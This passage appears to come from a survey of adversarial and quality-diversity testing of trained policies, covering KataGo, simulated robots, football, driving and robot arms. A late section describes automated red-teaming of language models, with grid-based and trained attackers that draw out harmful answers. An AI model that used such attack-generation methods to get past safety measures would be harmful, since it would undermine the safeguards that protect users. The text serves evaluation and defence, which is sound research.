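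With two added stones, KataGo's network made such a mistake in 92% of games without search, and in 13 of 19 games with 50 visits per move. A game counted as soon as one changed position fooled the program, and the search for such positions at 50 visits used about 90,000 evaluations by the tested program per game, so these figures are not error rates. Three amateur players reviewed 100 examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were worthless in 90 of them, and agreed about the rest after discussion. They recognised every bad move that a network made without search, but only 70% of those made with search.

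Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network takes recent moves as input along with the board, and the added stones imply that KataGo has just made a pointless move. They also note that anyone who could force KataGo to play a particular move could win much more easily, such as by making it resign.

Lan and colleagues found evidence that partly supports this objection. The tested networks relied heavily on the last move. In one example, KataGo's network found the right move when a different stone appeared to be the last one played. Lan and colleagues then averaged the network's preferences over two versions of the move history with different last moves. The share of games in which one added stone could mislead the network fell from 84% to 58%, but with two added stones the share fell only from 100% to 89%. The strange history was therefore part of the cause,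 though most games still contained a position that misled the network after averaging.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't steer a program into these positions, so they have not found a way to beat it. A program that only plays matches may never suffer from such errors. But people also use Go programs to analyse their own games, and beginners do put stones in settled territory, so the same unusual history could occur in a real game. Whether a start is realistic depends on how people will use the policy as well as on how it plays.

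### Learning where a policy is likely to fail

The realism objection is much weaker if testers choose only among starts that could arise in use. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, did this for a simulated car and humanoid. The car had to drive around a randomly generated track without hitting a wall, and the humanoid had to stay standing from a randomly chosen pose. The tester could choose the track or the pose but not the random events that followed.

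Random testing can take a very long time to find a rare failure. One typical humanoid policy trained for nearly 300,000 episodes and afterwards fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testers who ran it for another 300,000 episodes would still have about a 7% chance of seeing no fall.

Uesato and colleagues wanted to predict which starts would cause a failure, but the finished policy failed too rarely for a network to learn from it. They instead used records from training, when earlier versions of the policy had failed much more often. Each record gave the start, how far training had got, how much random noise was in the policy's actions, and whether the episode ended in failure. They left out the beginning of training, when the policy failed constantly, and trained a network on the rest to estimate the probability of failure from any start.

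To find a failure, the researchers drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and ran the finished policy from the one with the highest predicted risk. If the policy succeeded, they drew a new batch. Ranking took little time because only the chosen start had to be simulated.

| Median number of episodes needed | Car, random starts | Car, with predictor | Humanoid, random starts | Humanoid, with predictor |
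|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |

The typical saving was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Finding a fall took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, although training the predictor added another 70 minutes. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, rerunning the starts that had caused failures during training. This often helped, but one humanoid policy had learned to handle all of those starts and still failed from others.

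#### Estimating how often the policy fails

A tester who picks only dangerous starts will see far more failures than users will. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. Let $P(s)$ be the probability that start $s$ arises in use and $Q(s)$ the probability that the tester picks it. If $c_i$ is 1 when episode $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate over $n$ episodes is

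$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(s_i)}{Q(s_i)}\,c_i$$

Suppose one start in a thousand is hard, and the policy fails from hard starts 10% of the time and never from the others. Its true failure rate is one in 10,000. A tester who uses hard starts for half of 1,000 test episodes will see about 50 failures. Each failure is weighted by the normal frequency of hard starts divided by their frequency in the test, which is $0.001/0.5=0.002$, so the estimate is $50\times0.002/1000$, or one in 10,000. With random starts, 1,000 episodes would most likely have shown no failures.

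The estimate is right on average only if the tester has some chance of picking each start from which the policy can fail in use. If $Q(s)$ is zero for one of these starts, the test will miss failures from that start however long it runs.

Uesato and colleagues drew random starts and kept each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk of failure. A start with a 1% predicted risk had a 10% chance of being tested, and one with a 25% risk had a 50% chance. They prove that this gives the least noisy estimate if the predictions are exact. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence, they needed 750 episodes for the car instead of 11,000, and 15,000 for the humanoid instead of 510,000.

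These savings, 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a good estimate has to cover all the common kinds of failure, while a search can stop at the first failure of any kind. Uesato and colleagues see the accuracy of their estimates as evidence that the predictor had not overlooked a large group of failures. They could judge that accuracy only because they had also run millions of random episodes to measure the true rates, which most testers don't have the resources to do.

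Using a predictor to choose where tests start also helped select among 50 versions of a humanoid policy saved during training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 versions had never failed, so random testing could not rank them. The predictor's method picked a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. The versions did not become steadily safer as training went on, so taking the last one would have been a poor choice.

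#### When old failures are a poor guide

The method assumes that weaker versions fail in much the same places as the finished policy, though they can fail far more often. If an earlier version fails 100 times as often from every start, its records still show which starts are the most dangerous. Multiplying every prediction by the same number doesn't change the ranking or the final estimate.

Training may also remove one kind of failure and introduce another. The predictor would then assign a low risk to starting points that lead to the new failures, and the tester would seldom try them. With a limited number of episodes, the estimated failure rate would usually be too low. KataGo gives some reason for concern, since the adversary that beat its later versions by capturing rings did badly against a much earlier one. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones,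 which at most doubles the number of episodes needed. This protects against a bad predictor when failures are fairly common, but random tests will probably miss a very rare new failure too.

### Starts from which nobody could succeed

Uesato and colleagues took the humanoid's starting poses from recordings of another policy that had not fallen over, so they knew that staying upright was possible. Without this check, a search for the starts with the worst results can pick one from which no policy could succeed, and we learn nothing about the tested policy when it fails there.

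In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained one network to design mazes and another to find its way through them. When they rewarded the designer for making the other network fail, it could easily earn that reward by walling off the goal.

Regret avoids this problem by comparing the tested policy with what was possible. Let $U^*(s)$ be the best average score that any policy could get from start $s$, and $U_\pi(s)$ the tested policy's average score. The regret is

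$$R(s)=U^*(s)-U_\pi(s)$$

Suppose reaching the goal scores 1 and failing scores 0.

| Maze | Best possible score | Tested policy's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Winding corridor | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A search for the lowest score picks the walled-off goal, while a search for the highest regret picks the winding corridor. In a board game, regret is the gap $V(s)-W(s)$ between the best achievable score from a position and the policy's own score, if both are measured against the toughest possible opponent. A perfect player never calculates this gap. A lost position always has zero regret, because every policy loses from it against such an opponent.

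### Estimating the best possible result

In a solved game, an oracle gives the best possible result, but in other settings testers have to estimate it. Dennis and colleagues trained a second policy on the same mazes as the tested policy and rewarded the maze designer for mazes that only the second policy solved. If the second policy averages 0.8 on a maze and the tested policy averages 0.3, the regret (the gap between the best possible result and the tested policy's) is at least 0.5, since a better policy might score above 0.8. If both fail, the maze may be impossible, or the second policy may have the same weakness as the tested one.

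To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compared the second policy's best attempt with the first policy's average. This can exaggerate regret when luck plays a part. If two equally good policies each succeed half the time, the second has a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts, so the estimated regret will nearly always be about 0.5 instead of zero.

Policies trained on these high-regret mazes solved a difficult hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for policies trained against the purely hostile designer and none for those trained on random mazes. Although this is evidence about training, it also suggests that the search was finding mazes that were hard but solvable.

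Training a second policy takes a lot of computation, so researchers often rely on the first policy's own results. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes two estimates based on them. One subtracts the score that the policy's value network predicts from the highest score the policy has achieved from a given start. The other measures how far results exceed the network's predictions. Samvelyan warns that errors in these estimates can direct the search to unhelpful starts.

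These two estimates of regret seem poorly suited to finding blind spots. If a policy always fails from some start and its network correctly predicts failure, both estimates are close to zero, even if another policy would succeed every time. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined both on 2,500 simulated robot-navigation tasks. Neither reliably identified the tasks that the policy could solve only some of the time, and they often gave high scores to tasks the policy had already mastered.

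*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) penalizes any task with a success rate of zero, on the assumption that the task is probably impossible. That makes sense in training, where a policy learns little from a task it never solves. In a test, the penalty would hide solvable tasks that the policy always fails.

Regret can also be high when the policy has done nothing wrong. Suppose the goal is behind one of two identical doors and there is time to open only one. Wherever the goal is, a policy that always opened that door would score 1. A policy that can't tell which door is correct has to guess, so its regret can't be below 0.5 in both cases. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that training can stall when the search keeps returning to tasks whose regret can't be reduced.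 A test that looks only for the highest regret could also keep returning to such tasks and miss smaller faults that engineers could fix.

Testers may not need to estimate regret when they can easily check that a task is possible. Rutherford and colleagues draw 10,000 random tasks they know are solvable, run the policy ten times on each, and pick out the few per cent with the worst results. They then run the policy on those tasks again and report only the new results. Without the second run, bad luck would make the policy look worse than it is. If the policy had a 50% chance of solving each task, it would still fail all ten attempts on about ten of the 10,000.

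This works for navigation because a computer can quickly check whether a path to the goal exists. For most positions in Go, nobody yet knows for certain whether the player to move could have won.

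## Can a varied set of tests find more kinds of failure than one strong adversary?

A search for the worst starting points may return the same fault many times, and an adversary trained only to win gains nothing from finding a second way to win. In the four-region game, the best response never entered region C because it gained more in B. A tester who recorded the worst result from each region separately would have seen the faults in both B and C before anyone repaired B. Quality-diversity search similarly keeps the strongest example it finds of each of many kinds, instead of only the strongest overall.

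### Keeping one example of each kind

A widely used algorithm of this type is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user supplies a measure of quality (in testing, how badly the tested policy does) and one or more features by which to sort the candidates. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid of cells. The search then runs as follows:

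1. Create some candidates at random, measure them, and put each in the cell that matches its features. If two land in the same cell, keep the better one.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a slightly changed copy of the candidate in it.
3. Measure the copy and find its cell, which may not be the one its parent came from.
4. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy beats the candidate already there. Otherwise discard it.
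5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose a tester wants to know where a robot arm drops cups. The tester varies only the cup's distance from the arm, from 0 to 80 cm. The grid divides this range into four 20 cm cells. Quality is the share of attempts in which the robot drops the cup. Each change moves the cup by at most 20 cm.

| Candidate | Origin | Cups dropped | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
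| 10 cm | Random | 30% | Fills the 0–20 cm cell |
| 35 cm | Random | 0% | Fills the 20–40 cm cell |
| 15 cm | Changed from 10 cm | 80% | Replaces 10 cm |
| 45 cm | Changed from 35 cm | 10% | Fills the 40–60 cm cell |
| 12 cm | Changed from 15 cm | 60% | Discarded |
| 62 cm | Changed from 45 cm | 50% | Fills the 60–80 cm cell |

The grid now holds two serious weaknesses, at 15 cm and 62 cm. A search that kept only the worst result would have stayed at 15 cm. It couldn't have reached 62 cm in one move, and it would have discarded the intermediate results at 35 and 45 cm because the robot rarely dropped a cup there. MAP-Elites keeps such results unless it finds others in the same cells that make the robot drop cups more often. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four neural networks that their algorithm had produced, the ancestors often came from many different parts of the grid.

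*Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (2019) describes the algorithm's two aims as filling as many cells as possible and improving the best example in each. Researchers usually report two matching figures. If $q(c)$ is the quality of the best example in cell $c$, and empty cells count as 0, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{filled cells}}{\text{all cells}},\qquad \text{QD-score}=\sum_c q(c)$$

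In the cup example, coverage is 100% and the QD-score is $0.8+0+0.1+0.5=1.4$. One of the filled cells contains a position where the robot never dropped the cup, so full coverage doesn't mean the search found four kinds of failure.

Some cells may be impossible to fill, such as one for a very tall robot that weighs almost nothing. Mouret and Clune therefore measure coverage using only the cells that at least one run of any method filled. This avoids penalising a search for leaving impossible cells empty, but it also excludes fillable cells that every method missed.

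### Football situations that TiZero handles badly

Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, applied this kind of search to TiZero, a program that had trained for 45 days to play simulated 11-a-side football. Their method, MADRID, searches over starting situations, each defined by the positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. It sorts these situations by ball position into 160 cells covering the pitch.

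Quality is an estimate of regret. A reference policy plays from the situation against TiZero, and then TiZero plays from the same side against a copy of itself. A goal scored counts as 1 and a goal conceded as −1. If nobody scores within 128 steps, play stops and the result counts as 0. The estimate is the reference policy's average score minus TiZero's, over four attempts. MADRID used 51 reference policies, made up of 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three simple built-in bots. Each has 160 cells, so the full grid has 8,160.

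Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches. The first tried random situations without a grid. Its average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero usually outplayed the reference policies from random positions. The second used the grid but filled it with new random situations instead of modified copies of earlier ones. It did about as well as MADRID at first and then fell behind, so part of MADRID's success comes from the grid and the rest comes from building on situations it had already found.

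A nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero in about 90% of the situations MADRID found, and scored a goal in about 70%. Luck may have inflated these figures, since each cell keeps the highest of many estimates, each based on only four attempts. Replaying the stored situations would show how many of the weaknesses are real.

The researchers also watched the highest-ranked situations and described 11 weaknesses. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal for no apparent reason. Its players always sprinted, and three of its defenders failed to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball. Someone else might have counted fewer weaknesses, since several concern poor finishing, such as shooting from a narrow angle, shooting while running and hesitating before a shot.

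People identified the 11 weaknesses by watching TiZero play, and the grid recorded only the ball's position. Samvelyan and colleagues didn't make a similar list for the simpler searches or train an adversary against TiZero, so we can't tell how many of these weaknesses another test would have missed.

### One adversary for each type of accident

A more direct way to get variety is to give each adversary a different goal. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *AED*, which tests policies for driving a simulated car on a highway or a roundabout. Each adversary controls two or three other cars and succeeds only if there is an accident that is the tested policy's fault.

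The researchers considered accidents during left lane changes, accidents during right lane changes, and rear-end collisions. For each type, a language model wrote several reward functions and a person picked the best. AED then trained a separate adversary for each type, penalizing it for causing the other types. The comparison method, VDARS, trained three adversaries with a single handwritten reward.

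Qiu and colleagues report that AED found three or nearly three types of accident in every setting, while VDARS usually found one or two. The most common type in the first training run counts as 1, and each later run can add one new type, weighted by its share of the accidents in that run, so the totals can be fractional.

The weighting can understate how many failure types VDARS found. Against one highway policy, with two adversarial cars, VDARS caused right-lane-change accidents in 39.6% of simulations, left-lane-change accidents in 34.2% and rear-end collisions in 2.3%. If all three runs had exactly these rates, the weighted count would be $1+0.45+0.03=1.48$, even though VDARS had found every type. AED's rates in the same setting were 95%, 100% and 61%, so its advantage there was that it caused each type more often.

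Against another highway policy, VDARS never caused an accident during a right lane change, whereas AED's adversary for that type of accident caused one in every simulation. The roundabout results were more mixed. Against one policy there, VDARS caused rear-end collisions in 13.9% of simulations and AED in 3.3%. In another setting, AED's rate for left lane changes was 0%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it found nearly all three types in every setting.

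AED couldn't have reported a fourth type of failure, because Qiu and colleagues had fixed the list in advance. Their experiment shows that separate goals help find types that the tester can already name.

### Strong opponents and varied opponents

A tester who has generated hundreds of opponents can't keep them all, and how the tester chooses affects how strong and how varied the remaining ones are. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of choosing. Its algorithm improves the two sides of a game in turn, for example by looking for cats that catch the current mice and then for mice that escape those cats. Before each turn, it picks 50 players from one side as fixed opponents for the other.

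Random selection picks the 50 players without using any information about them, and behaviour selection picks players whose games look different in a picture of the play. The other two methods start with a tournament. Ranking selection picks players that are difficult for different opponents. Pareto selection prefers a player if no other player does at least as well against every opponent and better against some.

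Anne and colleagues ran each method 20 times in each of three games, with the same number of simulated games per run. The final players from all the runs then met in one large tournament, and the researchers sorted them into 50 groups according to which opponents they did well against. A run's coverage is the share of groups that contained at least one of its 50 players. The table gives median results for the left paddle in Pong and for the pursuers in a game where two pursuers chase two evaders.

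| Selection | Pong: best player's win rate | Pong: coverage | Pursuers: best player's win rate | Pursuers: coverage | Pursuers: weakest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 59.8% | 40% | 48.0% | 52% | 0.58 |
| Pareto | 59.9% | 46% | 45.2% | 44% | 0.48 |
| Behaviour | 53.8% | 54% | 37.5% | 54% | 0.49 |
| Random | 54.0% | 52% | 41.5% | 55% | 0.49 |

For the last column, they took the best score that any of the 50 players achieved against each opponent and reported the lowest of these scores. A figure above 0.5 means that every opponent in the tournament loses to at least one of the 50 players.

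In Pong, the two methods that produced the strongest left-hand players had the lowest coverage. Among the pursuers, random selection covered slightly more groups than ranking selection, but a typical random set faced at least one opponent that none of its members could beat. Strength and coverage don't always conflict, since ranking selection had both the highest win rate and the highest coverage for the cats in the cat-and-mouse game.

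The coverage figures are also less impressive than they look, because 50 players assigned at random to 50 equally likely groups would fill about 64% of the groups. Anne and colleagues therefore also counted the smallest number of opponents needed to beat every player in a set at least once. Two opponents were typically enough for the left-hand Pong players that behaviour selection chose, although those players had the highest coverage in the table.

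### Sorting tests by activity inside the network

Researchers usually choose features for a grid by guessing how failures will differ. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the features from the tested policy instead. They tested three models that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. Their method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that describe a simulated table-top scene, including the positions of the objects, the camera and the light.

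At the start of each attempt, Q-DEG records the activity in the last layer before the part of the model that produces actions. It reduces this activity to two numbers, which give the scene's position on a 100-by-100 grid. Scenes that produce similar activity are therefore close together on the grid, even if they look different to a person.

A scene's quality score is the share of four attempts that fail. If all four fail, the scene scores zero, because the task may be impossible and the researchers wanted some successes for retraining. Like other penalties on tasks with no successes, this rule can hide serious weaknesses. If a model fails in a scene 90% of the time, all four attempts will fail about 66% of the time, and the scene will then score zero.

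Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with a search that looked only for failures, giving each method 3,200 attempts. For two of the models, both methods found about the same number of scenes with mixed results. But the failure-only search kept returning to a few configurations, while Q-DEG's scenes differed more from one another, as measured by a separate image-recognition network. For the third model, which was harder to make fail, Q-DEG also found more scenes. This is better evidence for the value of variety than the MADRID study, because it compares Q-DEG with a search designed to make the policy fail as often as possible.

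Variety alone is easy to produce and not very useful. When Zhao and colleagues drew each of the 25 numbers from its whole allowed range, the scenes varied widely, but in most of them the models failed every time. For the three models, this method found an average of 0, 29 and 179 scenes in which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

These comparisons measure how different the scenes were, but very different scenes can produce the same failure. A robot that always reaches for the place where a bowl usually stands will fail for that one reason in many different-looking scenes. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar on a real robot arm, where one model often moved its gripper to the same empty part of the table.

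They also retrained each model on its own successes in the scenes each method found. One model then succeeded in an average of 79% of tests after retraining on Q-DEG's scenes, and 65% after retraining on those from the failure-only search. This suggests that Q-DEG's scenes exposed a wider range of weaknesses, although some of the test scenes came from Q-DEG.

### Distinct failures in language models

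In automated red-teaming, a program, usually a language model itself, writes inputs that may draw harmful answers from the language model being tested. Here too, a high success rate can hide a lack of variety, since a thousand successful inputs may all be rewordings of one. In his thesis, Samvelyan applies the same kind of grid search to language models and reports that it helped to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3.

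Recent studies report the variety of failures separately from the success of attacks. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts distinct confirmed failures per unit of time and how many of six threat categories they cover, and measures how far they differ from known examples. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the unsafe answers to each query and measures how much they differ. Its method found more unsafe answers than a rival method did in Llama models, but results were mixed for Qwen models.

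Training an attacker to succeed can reduce the variety of its attacks. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model in three separate runs and rewarded it only for succeeding. The average difference between its messages for the same request fell to between 0.61 and 0.63 times the starting level, while its success rate rose. In two runs, the difference first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times the starting level before falling.

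The measure compares numerical summaries of the messages and tends to rate longer messages as more alike. The messages had grown longer, so Tava also compared messages of similar length, which gave figures of 0.68 to 0.72. Nobody checked by hand how many distinct approaches remained.

Grid searches try to prevent this narrowing. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) combine 14 categories of harm with 11 styles of request to make a grid of 154 cells. They train four attackers, assign each some of the styles, and reassign the styles during training based on what each tends to produce. They report 27.63% better coverage and a 25.97% better QD-score than leading earlier methods, which train a single attacker. However, they also changed the reward and how training examples are stored, so the improvement can't be credited to the extra attackers alone.

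### What a full grid can hide

If the tester of the robot arm had sorted the cups by colour instead of distance, the failures at 15 cm and 62 cm could have fallen in the same cell, and the search would have kept only the worse one. The same can happen in MADRID. When the ball is in front of the goal, tendencies to hesitate and to shoot while running may fall in the same cell. Having 51 reference policies helps, because each has its own copy of that cell.

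Smaller cells raise the count without revealing anything new. With cells 5 cm wide, the cups at 12 cm and 15 cm would count as separate finds, though the robot probably drops both for the same reason. Six examples could cover every category in a list of six but only 4% of a 154-cell grid. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only when the methods use the same grid, and even then a different grid might reverse the methods' ranking.

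Weak examples can also fill a grid. Wang, Xue and colleagues count a cell as covered whether or not its example succeeds, so their coverage figure means little without the QD-score. A minimum standard for failure would help. In the cup example, coverage would fall from 100% to 50% if a position counted only when the robot dropped at least a quarter of the cups there. Sorting mistakes can inflate coverage too. Wang, Xue and colleagues use a language model to identify the style of each request. If such a model mislabelled 2% of 5,000 examples, 100 could land in the wrong cells, including some that should have stayed empty.

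A wider search also leaves fewer attempts for each cell. Suppose a failure turns up once in 1,000 random tries within its cell. A tester who spends 5,000 tries on that cell has a better than 99% chance of finding it, but only about a 3% chance if they spread those tries evenly over 160 cells. Improving on earlier finds can raise these odds but can't remove the trade-off. A 5,000-round run of MADRID took about 8.5 days. Q-DEG's 3,200 attempts were enough for only 800 scenes, which could fill at most 8% of a grid with 10,000 cells.

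### Training several adversaries separately

Testers can also train several adversaries independently and hope that they settle on different exploits. If each training run ends with exploit $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected number of different exploits after $n$ runs is

$$\sum_i\big[1-(1-p_i)^n\big]$$

Suppose a policy has five exploitable weaknesses and each run finds one of them. If all five are equally likely, ten runs will find about 4.5 of them on average. If one weakness turns up in 80% of runs and the others in 10%, 5%, 4% and 1%, ten runs will find only about 2.5 on average, and it would take 230 runs to have a 90% chance of finding the rarest. The Go adversaries that kept attacking rings look more like the uneven case.

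Separate runs add some variety. Tava used an automatic classifier to sort successful attacks into seven families. Each run had narrowed overall by the end of training, but not all in the same way. At that point, one family accounted for 79% of successes in one run, while the largest family in another run accounted for only 32%.

A search that shares what it finds between cells may get more from the same effort. Mouret and Clune report that a single run of MAP-Elites could give a picture that took 30 merged runs of an earlier algorithm, though they published no data for this comparison. They also cite a 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better examples for each cell than separate searches did. Both results come from design problems, where the aim was to produce good solutions rather than find another policy's faults.

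Separately trained adversaries have an important advantage when an exploit takes skill. MADRID changes 42 coordinates and Q-DEG changes 25 numbers, and existing policies then play the game. Neither method could find an exploit like the attack on KataGo, which takes dozens of coordinated moves. Anne and colleagues evolved the opponents' networks, but these had only two small hidden layers. Improving a network large enough to play Go through random changes would probably take far too long.

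AED's three adversaries and the four attackers of Wang, Xue and colleagues combine the two approaches. Each attacker goes through full training, and its assigned goal keeps it from learning the same exploit as the others. The tester has to specify the goals in advance, so the tests may still miss unfamiliar kinds of failure.

None of these studies compared one strong adversary, several independent ones and a quality-diversity search on the same budget, and then had people sort the failures without knowing which method found them. A solved game such as Connect Four would suit that experiment because an oracle could also show how many of the policy's errors all three methods missed.
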